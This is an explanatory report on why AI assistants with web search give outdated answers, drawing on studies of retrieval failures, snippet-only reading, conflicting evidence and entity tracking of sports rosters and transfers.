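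### The denial of Maduro's capture

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. A few hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several assistants about the capture. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, which its maker promotes as drawing on the web in real time, said no credible reporting supported the question's premise and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". According to the AI critic Gary Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, news organisations had already reported the capture, and Claude and Google's assistant answered correctly.

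*Wired* called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models with a training cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. The magazine quoted Marcus, who similarly argued that language models on their own are stuck in the past and that tools such as search are additions of varying reliability.

The Tow Center disagreed. It asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the error came from inconsistent decisions about when to search. It argued that when a company advertises live search, failing to use it for a simple question about current events is a product defect.

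As with Gordon's club, the cutoff alone doesn't explain why the assistants relied on stored knowledge, since Claude's model had one too. The Tow Center's reading has direct support in Perplexity's case. A company spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told *Wired* that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computing power on the answer.

The evidence about ChatGPT is weaker. Marcus found that it answered correctly a couple of hours after *Wired*'s test, and he assumed that OpenAI had patched the problem. If he was right, ChatGPT may have succeeded on 5 January because of the patch, not because it is inconsistent about when to search. It may also have searched on 3 January but found only older pages, which can't be checked because neither *Wired* nor OpenAI has published a record of its searches. A missed search is still more likely, because news reports were already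 easy to find.

The assistant's training data may have made it more likely to skip the search in this case. A question that assumes Maduro was captured seems to rest on a false premise if the model was trained on text from before the raid. Correcting the user is often the right response to a false premise, but here the assistant needed to search first.

The two readings also differ on who is responsible for catching the error. *Wired* advised readers to remember that assistants may be out of date. The Tow Center replied that users can't see or control the signals that determine whether the assistant searches. A user who has just read about the raid will notice if the assistant flatly denies it, but one who asks for the Lakers' point guard and is given last season's player may have no reason to doubt the answer.

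## Why a search can still end in the outdated answer

An assistant that searches can still name last season's player. In Kale's test of changed facts, most errors came after the model had decided to search. Four things can go wrong between that decision and the answer:

1. The query is bad. For example, "Anthony Gordon Newcastle winger" favours pages from before his transfer.
2. The query is reasonable, but none of the pages in the results contains the current value.
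3. A page in the results contains the current value, but the model doesn't open it.
4. The model reads the current value but gives the old one anyway.

Suppose the four steps succeed with probabilities q, r, o and u, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. The chance of a current answer is then

P = q × r × o × u

If every step works 95% of the time, P is about 0.81, so an assistant can get nearly one question in five wrong even if it does well at each step. Making one step perfect raises P only to about 0.86. The formula leaves out recoveries, such as a second search that makes up for a bad first query.

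Several of these failures can occur in one answer. In a paper published in October 2026, Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, whether the statement "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal" was accurate. The prompt was dated 8 August 2026, and the statement was wrong because Enrique Lores had taken over as CEO on 1 March. The model ran one search, restricted to paypal.com, using Chriss's name and the words "CEO PayPal leadership". It received 18 results, opened none and replied that the statement was accurate, citing an outdated article on that site.

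The query contained the old answer, and restricting the search to one site excluded news reports about the new chief executive. Whether this was also the second failure depends on whether any of the 18 results mentioned Lores. Opening the cited article would not have helped, because it was out of date too.

### Bad queries and missing pages

Kale's study gives the most direct evidence on queries. Two annotators examined 75 wrong answers per model, all about facts that had changed and all given after the model had searched. They saw the query, the results with their snippets, and the answer, and assigned each case to one of three types. The shares Kale reports for GPT-5 add up to more than 100%, so the table omits that model.

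| Model (August 2026) | Bad query | Poor sources | Good evidence, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 44.6% | 44.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.4% | 47.9% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.7% | 40.1% | 16.2% |

Kale gives one example of each type:

- Asked who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, a model searched for "OKF CEO". Without the year, the search led to a later chief executive, Renata Avila, instead of Pavel Richter. A query that omits the date can therefore produce an answer that is too new as well as one that is too old.
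- Asked who was president of Mozambique in 1996, a model searched for exactly that but relied on a New York Times article from 1975. It answered Samora Machel instead of Joaquim Chissano.
- Asked where the latest Summer Olympics took place, a model found a list of host cities that included Paris in 2024, but it answered Tokyo.

Searching a second time did not reliably lead to the right answer. GPT-5-mini correctly answered 84% of the changed-fact questions it searched for once and 68% of those it searched for twice. The questions that needed a second search were probably harder, so the lower accuracy doesn't mean that searching again made the answers worse.

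Even a good query can bring back old pages, because search engines rank pages mainly by how well they match the words of the query. *HOH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured this with monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024. The study compared successive copies and turned sentences whose facts had changed into questions with a current and an outdated answer. For example, the article on the basketball player Russell Westbrook listed his team as the Los Angeles Clippers in July and the Denver Nuggets in August.

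The researchers put both old and new versions of the articles into their own search engine. When it ranked documents only by matching words, the top five results included a current document for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. Giving newer documents more weight cut the share of questions with an outdated result to 50%, but it also cut the share with a current one to 70%. One likely reason is that an irrelevant page edited yesterday can rank above a correct page that is older. The old and new versions in this test were nearly identical, which made them harder to tell apart than most old and new pages on the web.

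### When the model does not open the page

Walters and colleagues designed their main experiment to rule out the first two failures. They collected 225 facts that had changed after the reported training cutoff of every model they tested: 62 changes to US drug labels, 52 facts about company finances, 47 sports transfers, 43 deaths, 13 changes of senior officers at large US companies and 8 new classifications of chemicals. Every prompt stated the date, and most allowed the model to reply that it could not verify the answer.

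The researchers tested Luna with OpenAI's own live search. In a second setting, they gave Luna and six setups of open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights) a saved list of ten search results for each of 223 facts. The list was the same whatever query the model wrote. For 62 facts, the researchers' reference page was not in the top ten, so they added it. Every model could therefore reach a page with the current value.

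With live search, Luna searched in all 1,747 of its attempts at questions about changed facts, but in 53.6% of them it answered from the snippets without opening a page. With the saved results, Luna's share of snippet-only answers was 9.9%, and the other models' shares ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for qwen3-8b, the smallest model.

Across all seven setups with saved results, 6.4% of snippet-only answers were stale (87 of 1,366), compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened (8 of 632). The gap was widest in sports, where 20.2% of the open models' snippet-only answers were stale (53 of 262), compared with 2.1% of their answers that cited an opened page (1 of 48). The 2.1% figure is imprecise because the sample is small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

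Sports questions account for most of the overall effect. Without the 262 sports answers, the stale rate for snippet-only answers falls from 6.4% to about 3.1% (34 of 1,104). A possible reason is that, for 33 of the 47 players, at least one snippet in the original results gave the old club. For 34 players, at least one snippet gave the new club, so at least 20 players had both clubs in their snippets and 13 had no snippet with the new one. For drug labels, by contrast, snippets contained the new wording for only 5 of the 62 changes and never contained an outdated value, so they had little that could help or mislead a model. The sports errors were the easiest to avoid, because the first line of a player's Wikipedia page usually gives the current club.

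Stale answers often came with a link that contradicted them, so a user who opened the link would have found the error. When the prompt asked an open question and requested a source, the cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 citations for stale answers, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers.

These comparisons don't prove that reading only snippets causes stale answers, because the models chose which pages to open. The model that opened the fewest pages was also the smallest, and it might have made more errors anyway. Luna opened pages about twice as often with the saved results as with live search, but its accuracy on plain open questions was slightly lower, at 91.8% compared with 93.5%. The two settings also used different search engines, which may have affected its accuracy.

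Snippets can be enough when they are current. Kale's outside pipeline used only titles and snippets and still did better than the models' own search. The risk of an outdated answer is greatest when the snippets mix old and new values or contain only old ones.

None of the 225 facts was a shop price, but snippets are probably especially risky for prices that change every few days. By the earlier estimate, a model that read a week-old snippet correctly would still usually give the wrong price.

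### When the model reads the current value but keeps the old one

To find out how many errors came from not reading the right page, Walters and colleagues put the page into the prompt. They used 50 false claims that a footballer or basketball player belonged to a club he had left in 2026. The table shows how often three models accepted these claims.

| Model | With a list of search results | With the player's Wikipedia page in the prompt |
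|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

gemma-4-31b had opened no page in any of its 14 failures, so for this model the problem was getting to the text, not understanding it. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of snippet-only answers, because the researchers, not the model, decided when it would see the page.

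qwen3-8b still accepted about one false claim in six with the page in front of it. With neither search nor the page, it accepted only 1 of 50. In the wider test it gave far fewer verdicts without search than with it, so it may have avoided errors by declining to judge, not by knowing the new clubs. Search results then gave it enough confidence, or enough outdated text, to endorse the old ones.

Ouyang and colleagues tested what happens when models from 2024 read current and outdated passages together. They gave each model a passage with the current answer and a related passage that didn't contain the answer, then added a passage with the outdated answer.

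| Model | Correct without the outdated passage | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.2% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% | 66.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.8% | 54.5% |

For the largest model, one outdated passage raised the share of wrong answers from 4.1% to 14.1%. Extra text alone can't explain this, because with six related passages and no outdated one, the model was still correct 92.6% of the time. The prompt included the current date, the date of each passage, and an instruction to prefer the newest information.

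Changing the order of the passages did not solve the problem, because the order that helped one model hurt another. Given only the current and the outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B was correct 90% of the time when the current passage came first and 75% when it came last. Qwen 2.5 7B was correct 42% of the time when the current passage came first and 70% when it came last.

The models gave more wrong answers when the search found only outdated passages than when it found neither current nor outdated ones. In the second case, they more often responded that they didn't know. An assistant asked about Westbrook in August 2024 could therefore be more likely to answer wrongly if it found only July's article than if it found nothing.

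#### The contest between the two clubs inside the model

Walters and colleagues also looked inside three open models to see how a model can answer with an old club instead of a new one. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the final layer produces the scores that determine the next word. The logit lens calculates what those scores would be if the model stopped at an earlier layer. The researchers checked the results with a second method, the Jacobian lens, which also turns a layer's internal state into word scores.

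For each transfer they wrote two prompts. Both stated that the player belonged to the old club, gave some true facts about him and asked which club he plays for. The second prompt also included his current Wikipedia page. Each prompt ended with the start of an answer, such as "Anthony Gordon plays for", and the researchers compared the scores of the two clubs at that point:

Δnew = score of the new club with the page − its score without the page

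Δold = score of the old club with the page − its score without the page

If the page works as it should, Δnew is positive and Δold is negative. For Gordon, at layer 35 of qwen3-8b, Δnew was +15.59 for Barcelona and Δold was −5.96 for Newcastle United. Barcelona therefore gained 21.55 points on Newcastle, and qwen3-8b answered Barcelona. Given the same prompt, gpt-oss-20b still answered Newcastle.

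The next table shows the average changes over the upper third of each model's layers, measured with the logit lens. The sizes of these changes are comparable only within one model.

| Model | Final answer | Cases | Δnew | Δold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-8b | New club | 40 | +9.46 | −7.39 |
| qwen3-8b | Old club | 13 | +3.42 | −2.41 |
| gpt-oss-20b | New club | 23 | +2.34 | −2.39 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Old club | 34 | +0.92 | −0.81 |
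| gemma-4-31b | New club | 62 | +19.03 | −21.19 |
| gemma-4-31b | Old club | 9 | +5.67 | −0.48 |

In all three models, the page raised the new club's score even when the model answered with the old club, so the model had not simply ignored the page. When qwen3-8b and gpt-oss-20b failed, the new club ranked above the old one early in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few layers. When gemma-4-31b failed, the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

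This analysis describes the failure but doesn't establish its cause. To find the cause, researchers would have to change the internal values at a particular layer and see whether the answer changed. Both prompts also stated the old club as a fact, so the model may have favored the prompt over the page, rather than its own stored knowledge over the page. A user who simply asks for Gordon's club doesn't supply that statement.

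Another possible cause is that the retrieved pages come after the user's question, which may be many thousands of words back by the end of the search. Walters and colleagues reran 157 failed attempts to find the one outdated line in a list of facts, repeating the full prompt after each page the model opened. Of these reruns, 41 (26%) succeeded. Some may have succeeded by chance, since the researchers reran only failures, but the change is easy to make and needs no new model.

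### Is the main problem finding the evidence or using it?

Studies differ on which failures matter most. The answer affects what a company should fix, because a better search engine won't help a model that misuses good pages.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, concluded that the main problem was retrieval. From 9 to 22 February 2026, the team, mostly at Stanford University, put 2,100 questions to six chatbots with search turned on. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages from that day's BBC News articles. The questions were about details such as a figure, a place or the source of a quotation.

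Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.6%, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o-mini 69.0%. Answer options raised these scores. When the researchers repeated the test on 6 April, average accuracy was 87% with the options and 70% to 71% without them. Even with the options, turning search off lowered accuracy on the English questions by 31 to 46 percentage points.

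Three language models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers into eight types.

| Type of error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found no relevant page, or too little material | 581 | 38.8% |
| Found a page on the same topic with different details | 490 | 32.7% |
| Gave the answer in an unusable format | 137 | 9.2% |
| Overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or prior beliefs | 123 | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 67 | 4.5% |
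| Misread the correct page | 49 | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or gave outdated information | 27 | 1.8% |
| Dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5% |

The first two types make up 71.5% of the errors. According to the team's summary, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), models that retrieved a correct source almost always extracted the correct answer. In one of its examples, the question was what share of sailors in the world's merchant fleet are Indian. BBC Hindi had reported 7%, but the model found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi for every chatbot, at 79% on average, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages.

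The three models that labeled the errors agreed on the type for only 54.5% of them, and each chose a different type for 9.4%, so the labels are less certain than they appear from the counts. Access to the BBC's articles may also have affected the results. The BBC restricts automated copying of its pages, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited it, while Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of its responses. Some failures to find a page may therefore be due to legal limits rather than poor searching, although a chatbot could also get the right answer from another news site.

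Similarly, in Kale's results, bad queries and poor sources accounted for 84% to 89% of the errors on changed facts for the three models in the earlier table.

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. It used 144 questions about fast-changing facts from three existing tests: 49 from FreshQA that required more than one step of reasoning, 31 from a set designed for repeated searching, and 64 from SealQA, whose writers had revised each question until leading models consistently failed it. With search and a high level of reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered 70.1% correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.6%.

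Their tracing method, TREKTRACE, applies two separate tests to each wrong answer:

1. The retrieval test checks whether the search results included the reference pages or other pages with the same information. If they didn't, a language model judges the queries. Poor queries count as a query failure, and adequate ones as a retrieval failure.
2. The reasoning test gives the original model only the reference pages and asks the question again. If it still fails, the method records an error of interpretation. If it succeeds, the model tries again with the other retrieved pages included. A failure at this point counts as distraction, because the model could answer until it had to deal with the extra pages.

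For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of the failures involved a problem with reasoning and 27.8% a problem with queries or retrieval. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Each pair adds up to more than 100% because one wrong answer can involve both problems. Most of the reasoning problems were due to distraction. Two people also checked 94 of the study's traced errors, and their labels closely matched the method's.

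The percentages are based on few cases. Combined with the published significance tests, they work out to 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 had 43 answers marked as wrong, but Hu and colleagues first excluded those where the answer key or the marking was wrong. In about three-quarters of the answer-key errors, the true answer had changed since the key was written.

| Study | Questions | Problems finding evidence | Problems using evidence |
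|---|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues | Details from same-day news | 71.5% | At most 28.5% |
| Kale | Single facts that had changed | 84–89% | 11–16% |
| Hu and colleagues | Hard questions about fast-changing facts | 23–28% | 89–100% (overlaps with the previous column) |

#### Do the labels explain the difference?

The studies disagree partly because they count failures differently. Kale's annotators recorded only the earliest failure that could explain a wrong answer, so if the query was bad, they didn't record any later mistake. Applying this rule to Hu and colleagues' cases would move 3 of GPT-5.4's 18 failures and 6 of Gemini's 26 out of the reasoning category. Reasoning would still account for 72% and 77% of the failures, so the counting rule can't explain the whole disagreement.

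The definition of retrieval matters more. Hu and colleagues count a page as retrieved if its address was in the results, even if the model never opened it. Suzgun and colleagues focus on the page the model used. If a chatbot had the right article in its results but answered from a similar one, Suzgun and colleagues could call the error a retrieval problem, while Hu and colleagues would call it distraction. Moving all 490 errors of this type out of the retrieval category would cut its share in the Stanford test from 71.5% to 38.8%. That is an extreme case, because the right article was probably missing from the results for some of these errors. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that their categories don't cleanly separate the search system from the model, since the model writes the queries and chooses the sources.

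#### Do harder questions explain it?

Question difficulty may explain this. Kale kept only questions that one good search could answer, and most of the Stanford questions asked for one detail from one article. A model that finds the right page is unlikely to misread such a simple answer, so most errors must come from the search. Many of Hu and colleagues' questions require a model to combine or compare several facts, which creates more chances for error after the search. They found that errors of interpretation became more common as the questions got harder.

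But a question that needs several facts should also be harder to search for, and the two leading models still had relatively few retrieval failures, probably in part because of their search tools. GPT-5.4 scored 70.1% with OpenAI's own search and 48.6% without searching, but only 41.0% with an outside tool called Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. Hu and colleagues traced failures only for the leading setups. They would probably have found many more retrieval failures on the same 144 questions if they had traced GPT-5.4's errors with DuckDuckGo. Kale also limited models to two searches, while Hu and colleagues' models could keep searching as they reasoned. The main weakness therefore depends on the search tool and the model as well as the question.

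#### Does conflicting evidence explain it?

The evidence for this explanation is more direct, because two of the studies added conflicting pages and found that the answers changed. In Hu and colleagues' distraction cases, the model answered correctly when it had only the reference pages and failed when it also had the other results. Ouyang and colleagues found a similar effect from a single outdated passage. Hu and colleagues reran only questions that the model had already failed, which would exaggerate the effect, but Ouyang and colleagues used a broad sample of 10,000 questions.

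The Stanford questions involved much less of this conflict. A detail first reported that morning usually has no earlier value, so few old pages can be confused with it. Outdated information and confused dates accounted for only 1.8% of the errors, although some errors in the "different details" category also involved dates. The high retrieval share in that study is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot would handle a player with three years of articles about his former club.

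Pages can also conflict when all of them are current. For example, a page about record sales in the United States can mislead a model that needs the worldwide record. In a separate controlled test, Hu and colleagues found that outdated pages alone harmed newer models less than a mixture of misleading pages did. Their distraction figures therefore don't measure how often models choose an old value over a new one.

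Difficulty and conflict together explain the direction of the disagreement but not its size. Ouyang and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues in their controlled test, varied the amount of conflict while keeping the questions the same, but neither experiment measured how this changed the balance between failures to find evidence and failures to use it. The three studies that sorted failures this way differed in their questions, models and search tools. Running Hu and colleagues' tracing method on Kale's 288 questions would be a good test, since those questions are easy but concern facts with well-documented earlier values.

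Questions about transfers have the same combination. They need only one fact, but many web pages still give the old one. In the test of 50 false claims about players' clubs, every list of search results included a page with the new club. gemma-4-31b still accepted 14 of the claims because it didn't open that page. When it was given the page, it accepted none. Kale's categories would probably record this failure as poor sources, and Hu and colleagues' as distraction, so neither study shows how often wrong answers come from not opening the right page.

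## Keeping track of players, teams and trades

Naming Gordon's club takes one fact from one page. Other questions about sport require an assistant to combine several reports, which may describe the same player at different times. This is entity tracking: keeping straight which person, team or product a text refers to, and what state each is in after a series of changes. It involves three tasks:

- Settling which entity the question is about. "Did the Panthers win?" could refer to the Carolina Panthers, who play American football, or the Florida Panthers, who play ice hockey. An assistant can retrieve pages about one team and answer about the other. Players share names too, as the two Anthony Gordons do.
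- Updating the entity's state as events happen. A club may sign a player, lend him to another club or trade him. In American leagues it can also waive him, which means giving up his contract so that other teams can claim it.
- Listing a whole set. A roster is right only if it names every current player and nobody else.

### A series of transfers worked by hand

Emil Tarrant, an invented Welsh footballer, has a club that holds his contract and a club he can play for, and either can change. When he signs for a new club, it holds his contract at once, but he can't play for it until it registers him. A loan changes only the club he can play for, and only until the loan's end date. Rumours and national team matches change neither.

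| Date | Headline or event | Contract with | Can play for | Team in the latest headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | "Northport sign and register Tarrant" | Northport | Northport | Northport |
| 12 October 2025 | "Tarrant scores twice for Wales" | Northport | Northport | Wales |
| 8 January 2026 | "Southmere close in on Tarrant" (a rumour) | Northport | Northport | Southmere |
| 20 January 2026 | "Tarrant joins Eastmoor" (on loan until 30 June) | Northport | Eastmoor | Eastmoor |
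| 1 July 2026 | The loan is over, but there is no headline | Northport | Northport | Eastmoor |
| 20 July 2026 | "Southmere sign Tarrant" (not yet registered) | Southmere | No club | Southmere |
| 14 August 2026 | "Southmere register Tarrant" | Southmere | Southmere | Southmere |

On four of the seven dates, a reader who relies on the latest headline is wrong about where Tarrant can play, and on four, though not the same four, is wrong about his contract.

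The hardest date is 1 July 2026, because nothing new has appeared and sorting the search results by date doesn't help. The reader has to remember that the January report gave an end date and that Northport still held the contract. A current squad list on Northport's website would give the answer without these steps.

### Can language models follow a series of changes?

Researchers can test this ability by putting the whole history into the prompt, so missing information can't explain a wrong answer. Kim and Schuster (*Entity Tracking in Language Models*, 2023) described the contents of seven boxes, followed by up to 12 operations that put objects in, took them out or moved them between boxes. The model then had to state what each box contained.

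They first showed that such a test can easily mislead. An earlier study had recovered the correct state of 75–76% of laboratory beakers from models' internal values. But 62.7% of the beakers were still in their starting state, and many other states could be inferred from a single instruction, such as one to drain the beaker. In the 12.4% of cases that required real tracking, accuracy was 3.1%. Tests on rosters carry the same risk. If 20 of 25 players stay at a club, a model that repeats last season's list gets 80% of its entries right without tracking any transfers.

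Kim and Schuster therefore grouped their results by how many operations had changed each box. Of the four models in their main comparison, only GPT-3.5 consistently beat a baseline that guessed among the objects mentioned with the box. After seven changes to a box, GPT-3.5 was still right more than 25% of the time. The two Flan-T5 models mostly repeated the original contents, in effect giving stale answers even though the prompt contained every change.

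Later models did better. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) found that extra training on computer code generally helped, while extra training on mathematics had no consistent benefit. The best model, Code Llama 70B-Instruct, was right for 64.9% of the boxes that had changed at least once. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) reported that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track state, especially when they wrote out their reasoning. The previous generation of models often failed after a certain number of steps.

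#### Reading the event but losing the state

In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave Gemma-4-26b a description of three to five objects in named places and a history of swaps between those places. The model had to answer without reasoning first. The ranges in the table cover the tests with three, four and five objects.

| Number of swaps | Correct place for an object in the last swap | Correct place for an object that never moved | Correct report of the last swap |
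|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 88–94% | 35–100% | 100% |
| 3 | 60–75% | 29–62% | 100% |
| 4 | 40–71% | 17–29% | 100% |

Gemma could always report the last swap, so it had access to the text but failed to work out the result. It did worst on objects that had not moved, which are like players who stay with their team while others are traded.

Reasoning let the models that Dai and Fan compared track histories several times longer. In a separate experiment, they altered Gemma's internal values so that its immediate answers put objects in the wrong place. With reasoning on, Gemma gave the right place in 38 of 39 replies, because it restated the starting positions and applied the swaps again in order.

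*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) found a similar benefit from reasoning in a task where a model had to move unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Messages reported when a file's lock had been switched, but not whether the file was now locked, so the model had to work that out from the history, all of which stayed in the prompt. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke a lock. With reasoning, 1.4% to 2.3% did. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning reduced the rate from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

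Earlier notes were a poor substitute for fresh reasoning. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked before a new message meant that it was locked. Without reasoning, the model wrongly moved the file in 31 cases when the note was in the prompt and in 10 when it wasn't. With both the note and fresh reasoning, it still moved the file in 21. When the model reasoned, labelling each message with its place in the sequence cut these errors from 26 to 13 in a rerun. Dates on transfer reports might also help, although nobody in this study tested that.

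There are also theoretical limits to how much a model can track. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces a test with up to about 64,000 changes, and argues that understanding much real-world code requires more tracking than current models can manage. A footballer's career involves far fewer changes, so for rosters these limits matter less than the failures after three or four swaps.

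#### Players who return, share a name or never left

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how CodeLlama-13B solves the box task internally. They trained simple classifiers to read the locations of objects from the model's internal values just before it answered. The classifiers were almost 90% accurate at telling whether an object was in the box in question, but less than 30% accurate at telling where each mentioned object was. The model apparently did not keep a running record of all the boxes, but collected the information it needed about one box when the question came.

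This shortcut can cause errors when an object is removed from a box. When the model reads "Remove the jar from Box 2", it marks the jar as removed without recording which box it came from. That works if there is only one jar and it never comes back. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which the shortcut would fail and wrote 300 examples of each. The table shows how often the model wrongly left the object out.

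| Situation in the box test | Equivalent on a roster | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone removes an object and puts it in another box | A released player joins another team | 62% | 1% |
| Two boxes hold objects of the same name, and one leaves | Two players share a name, and one leaves | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes an object from a box that never held it | A false report has a player leaving a team he isn't on | 84% | 49% |

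When the researchers erased the "removed" mark, the missing object came back in 59% to 74% of the failures in the last two rows, which is good evidence that the mark caused most of them. Erasing it worked less well for objects that moved to another box, where the model also has to put two events in the right order. The two models date from 2023 and 2024 and answered without reasoning. The larger one almost never failed in the first situation.

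### One player under several names

A model also has to recognise a player under different names, such as "Cristiano Ronaldo" and "CR7". Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2025), in *LLMs as Repositories of Factual Knowledge*, tried to improve this with entity-aware fine-tuning. They took Wikipedia and Wikibooks text about 28 footballers, basketball players and racing drivers, marked up the names in five ways, and trained two small models, GPT-2 XL and OLMo 1B, on the marked-up text. In one version, every name for Ronaldo carried the same identifier.

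The researchers then measured how often a model gave the same answer when they used a different name for the athlete or reworded the question. The identifiers raised GPT-2's agreement across names from 28% to 38%, but lowered OLMo's from 13% to 8%. OLMo's agreement across rewordings fell from 44% to 6%. Replacing all the variants with one standard name raised OLMo's agreement across names to 33%, but lowered its agreement across rewordings to 9%.

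These mixed results measure consistency, not accuracy. A model that always named Ronaldo's former club, however the question was worded, would score 100%, so the study gives no reason to expect this kind of training to correct outdated answers about players.

### Why full rosters are harder than single players

A small chance of error on each player adds up to a much larger chance of at least one error in a team's roster. If each of n entries is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that the whole list is right is pⁿ. With p = 0.98, a 15-player basketball roster has a 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%, chance of being fully right. For a 53-player American football roster, the chance is 0.98⁵³, or about 34%. To get the football roster fully right 95% of the time, an assistant would have to get no more than about one entry in 1,000 wrong.

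Independence is doubtful, however, because an assistant often copies many entries from one page, and one trade can change several of them. Suppose it finds the current squad page nine times in ten and copies it perfectly. Otherwise it copies last season's page, on which a fifth of the entries are wrong. The average accuracy per entry is then

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98

That is the same as before, but now the whole list is right 90% of the time, whatever its length. When a list of 15 is wrong, it has three errors.

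An accuracy of 98% per entry isn't enough to work out how often a whole list is correct, because that also depends on how errors cluster. For 15 players, the chance of a perfect list could be anywhere from 70%, if no list contains more than one error, to 98%, if all the errors fall in the same few lists. For 53 players, it could be anywhere from 0 to 98%. A test of rosters therefore has to score complete lists as well as single entries.

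An assistant that can't find a complete list has to assemble one from separate facts. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of task with 1,608 questions about invented future events involving real players, teams and brands, so models could not answer from stored knowledge. Qwen3-32B answered 91% of the questions correctly when it was given all the necessary facts, but only 18% when it had to search for them.

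GPT-5, which the researchers tested only with search, scored 33%. It found 31% of the necessary facts when a question needed one to five, but only 8% when a question needed 11 or more. Models often stopped searching too soon. The conditions were harsh, though, because the simulated search engine gave useful results only for queries about one fact at a time. On the real web, a single query can bring up a team's entire roster.

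### Questions that take two steps

To answer "Who coaches the club that Gordon plays for?", an assistant must find his current club and then that club's current coach. If it starts from Newcastle United, it can name Newcastle's coach correctly and still give the wrong answer.

Because both facts can change, a stored answer expires faster. If players change clubs at an average rate r₁ and clubs change coaches at a rate r₂, independently of each other, the chance that both facts still hold after a time t is

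P(t) = e^(−r₁t) × e^(−r₂t) = e^(−(r₁ + r₂)t)

In the earlier example, where r₁ was 1/3 per year, a club stored at the February cutoff had a 0.77 probability of still being right in early December. If coaches last 18 months on average, r₂ is 2/3 per year, and the stored coach of the player's club has only about a 0.45 probability of being right. Stale facts can therefore make two-step questions much harder, even for a model that combines the two facts perfectly.

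PAT-Questions, by Meem and colleagues, contains 6,172 questions, of which 3,290 require two steps. Some of these ask for the coach or home ground of a player's present or previous team. The results are now mainly of historical interest. Without retrieval, GPT-3.5 got 11.7% of the one-step questions and 9.3% of the two-step ones right, based on the correct answers for December 2023. When given passages from a Google search, it improved to 15.5% on one-step questions but fell to 7.6% on two-step ones.

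The search placed the right evidence among its top five results for only 19% of the one-step questions and 15% of the two-step ones. Search assistants of the time also did poorly on a sample of 50 two-step questions. New Bing answered nine correctly and GPT-4 with web access answered six. For 38 of the other 44, GPT-4 replied that the information was unavailable, so most of its failures weren't stale answers.

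### A cause of its own, or plain staleness?

Most roster errors could occur simply because the assistant never had the current information, rather than because it tracks changes poorly. When Mousavi and colleagues tested 24 models from 2019 to 2024 on 130 facts, including athletes' teams, 21 of the models gave more outdated answers than answers that had never been right. For GPT-4, 13% of answers were outdated and 7% had never been right. Providing a document with the current value corrected 98% of the outdated answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct and 86% from Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only 17% from GPT-2. In tests by Walters and colleagues, gemma-4-31b stopped accepting false claims about players' clubs once it had the player's page.

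The share of outdated answers can't settle the question, however, because weak tracking produces them too. Flan-T5 repeated the original contents of the boxes, and without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's answers about the locks favoured the old value. An assistant would answer "Eastmoor" in July if it had overlooked the end date of Tarrant's loan or if it had seen nothing since January. The corrections are better evidence for plain staleness, but each document stated the current value, so the models had no series of events to work through.

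The lock and swap experiments show that tracking can fail even when no information is missing. But they used fairly small open models on artificial tasks, and reasoning removed most of the errors. In the Stanford team's news test of February 2026, mix-ups between people, organisations or places made up only 4.5% of errors, although that test had no questions about rosters.

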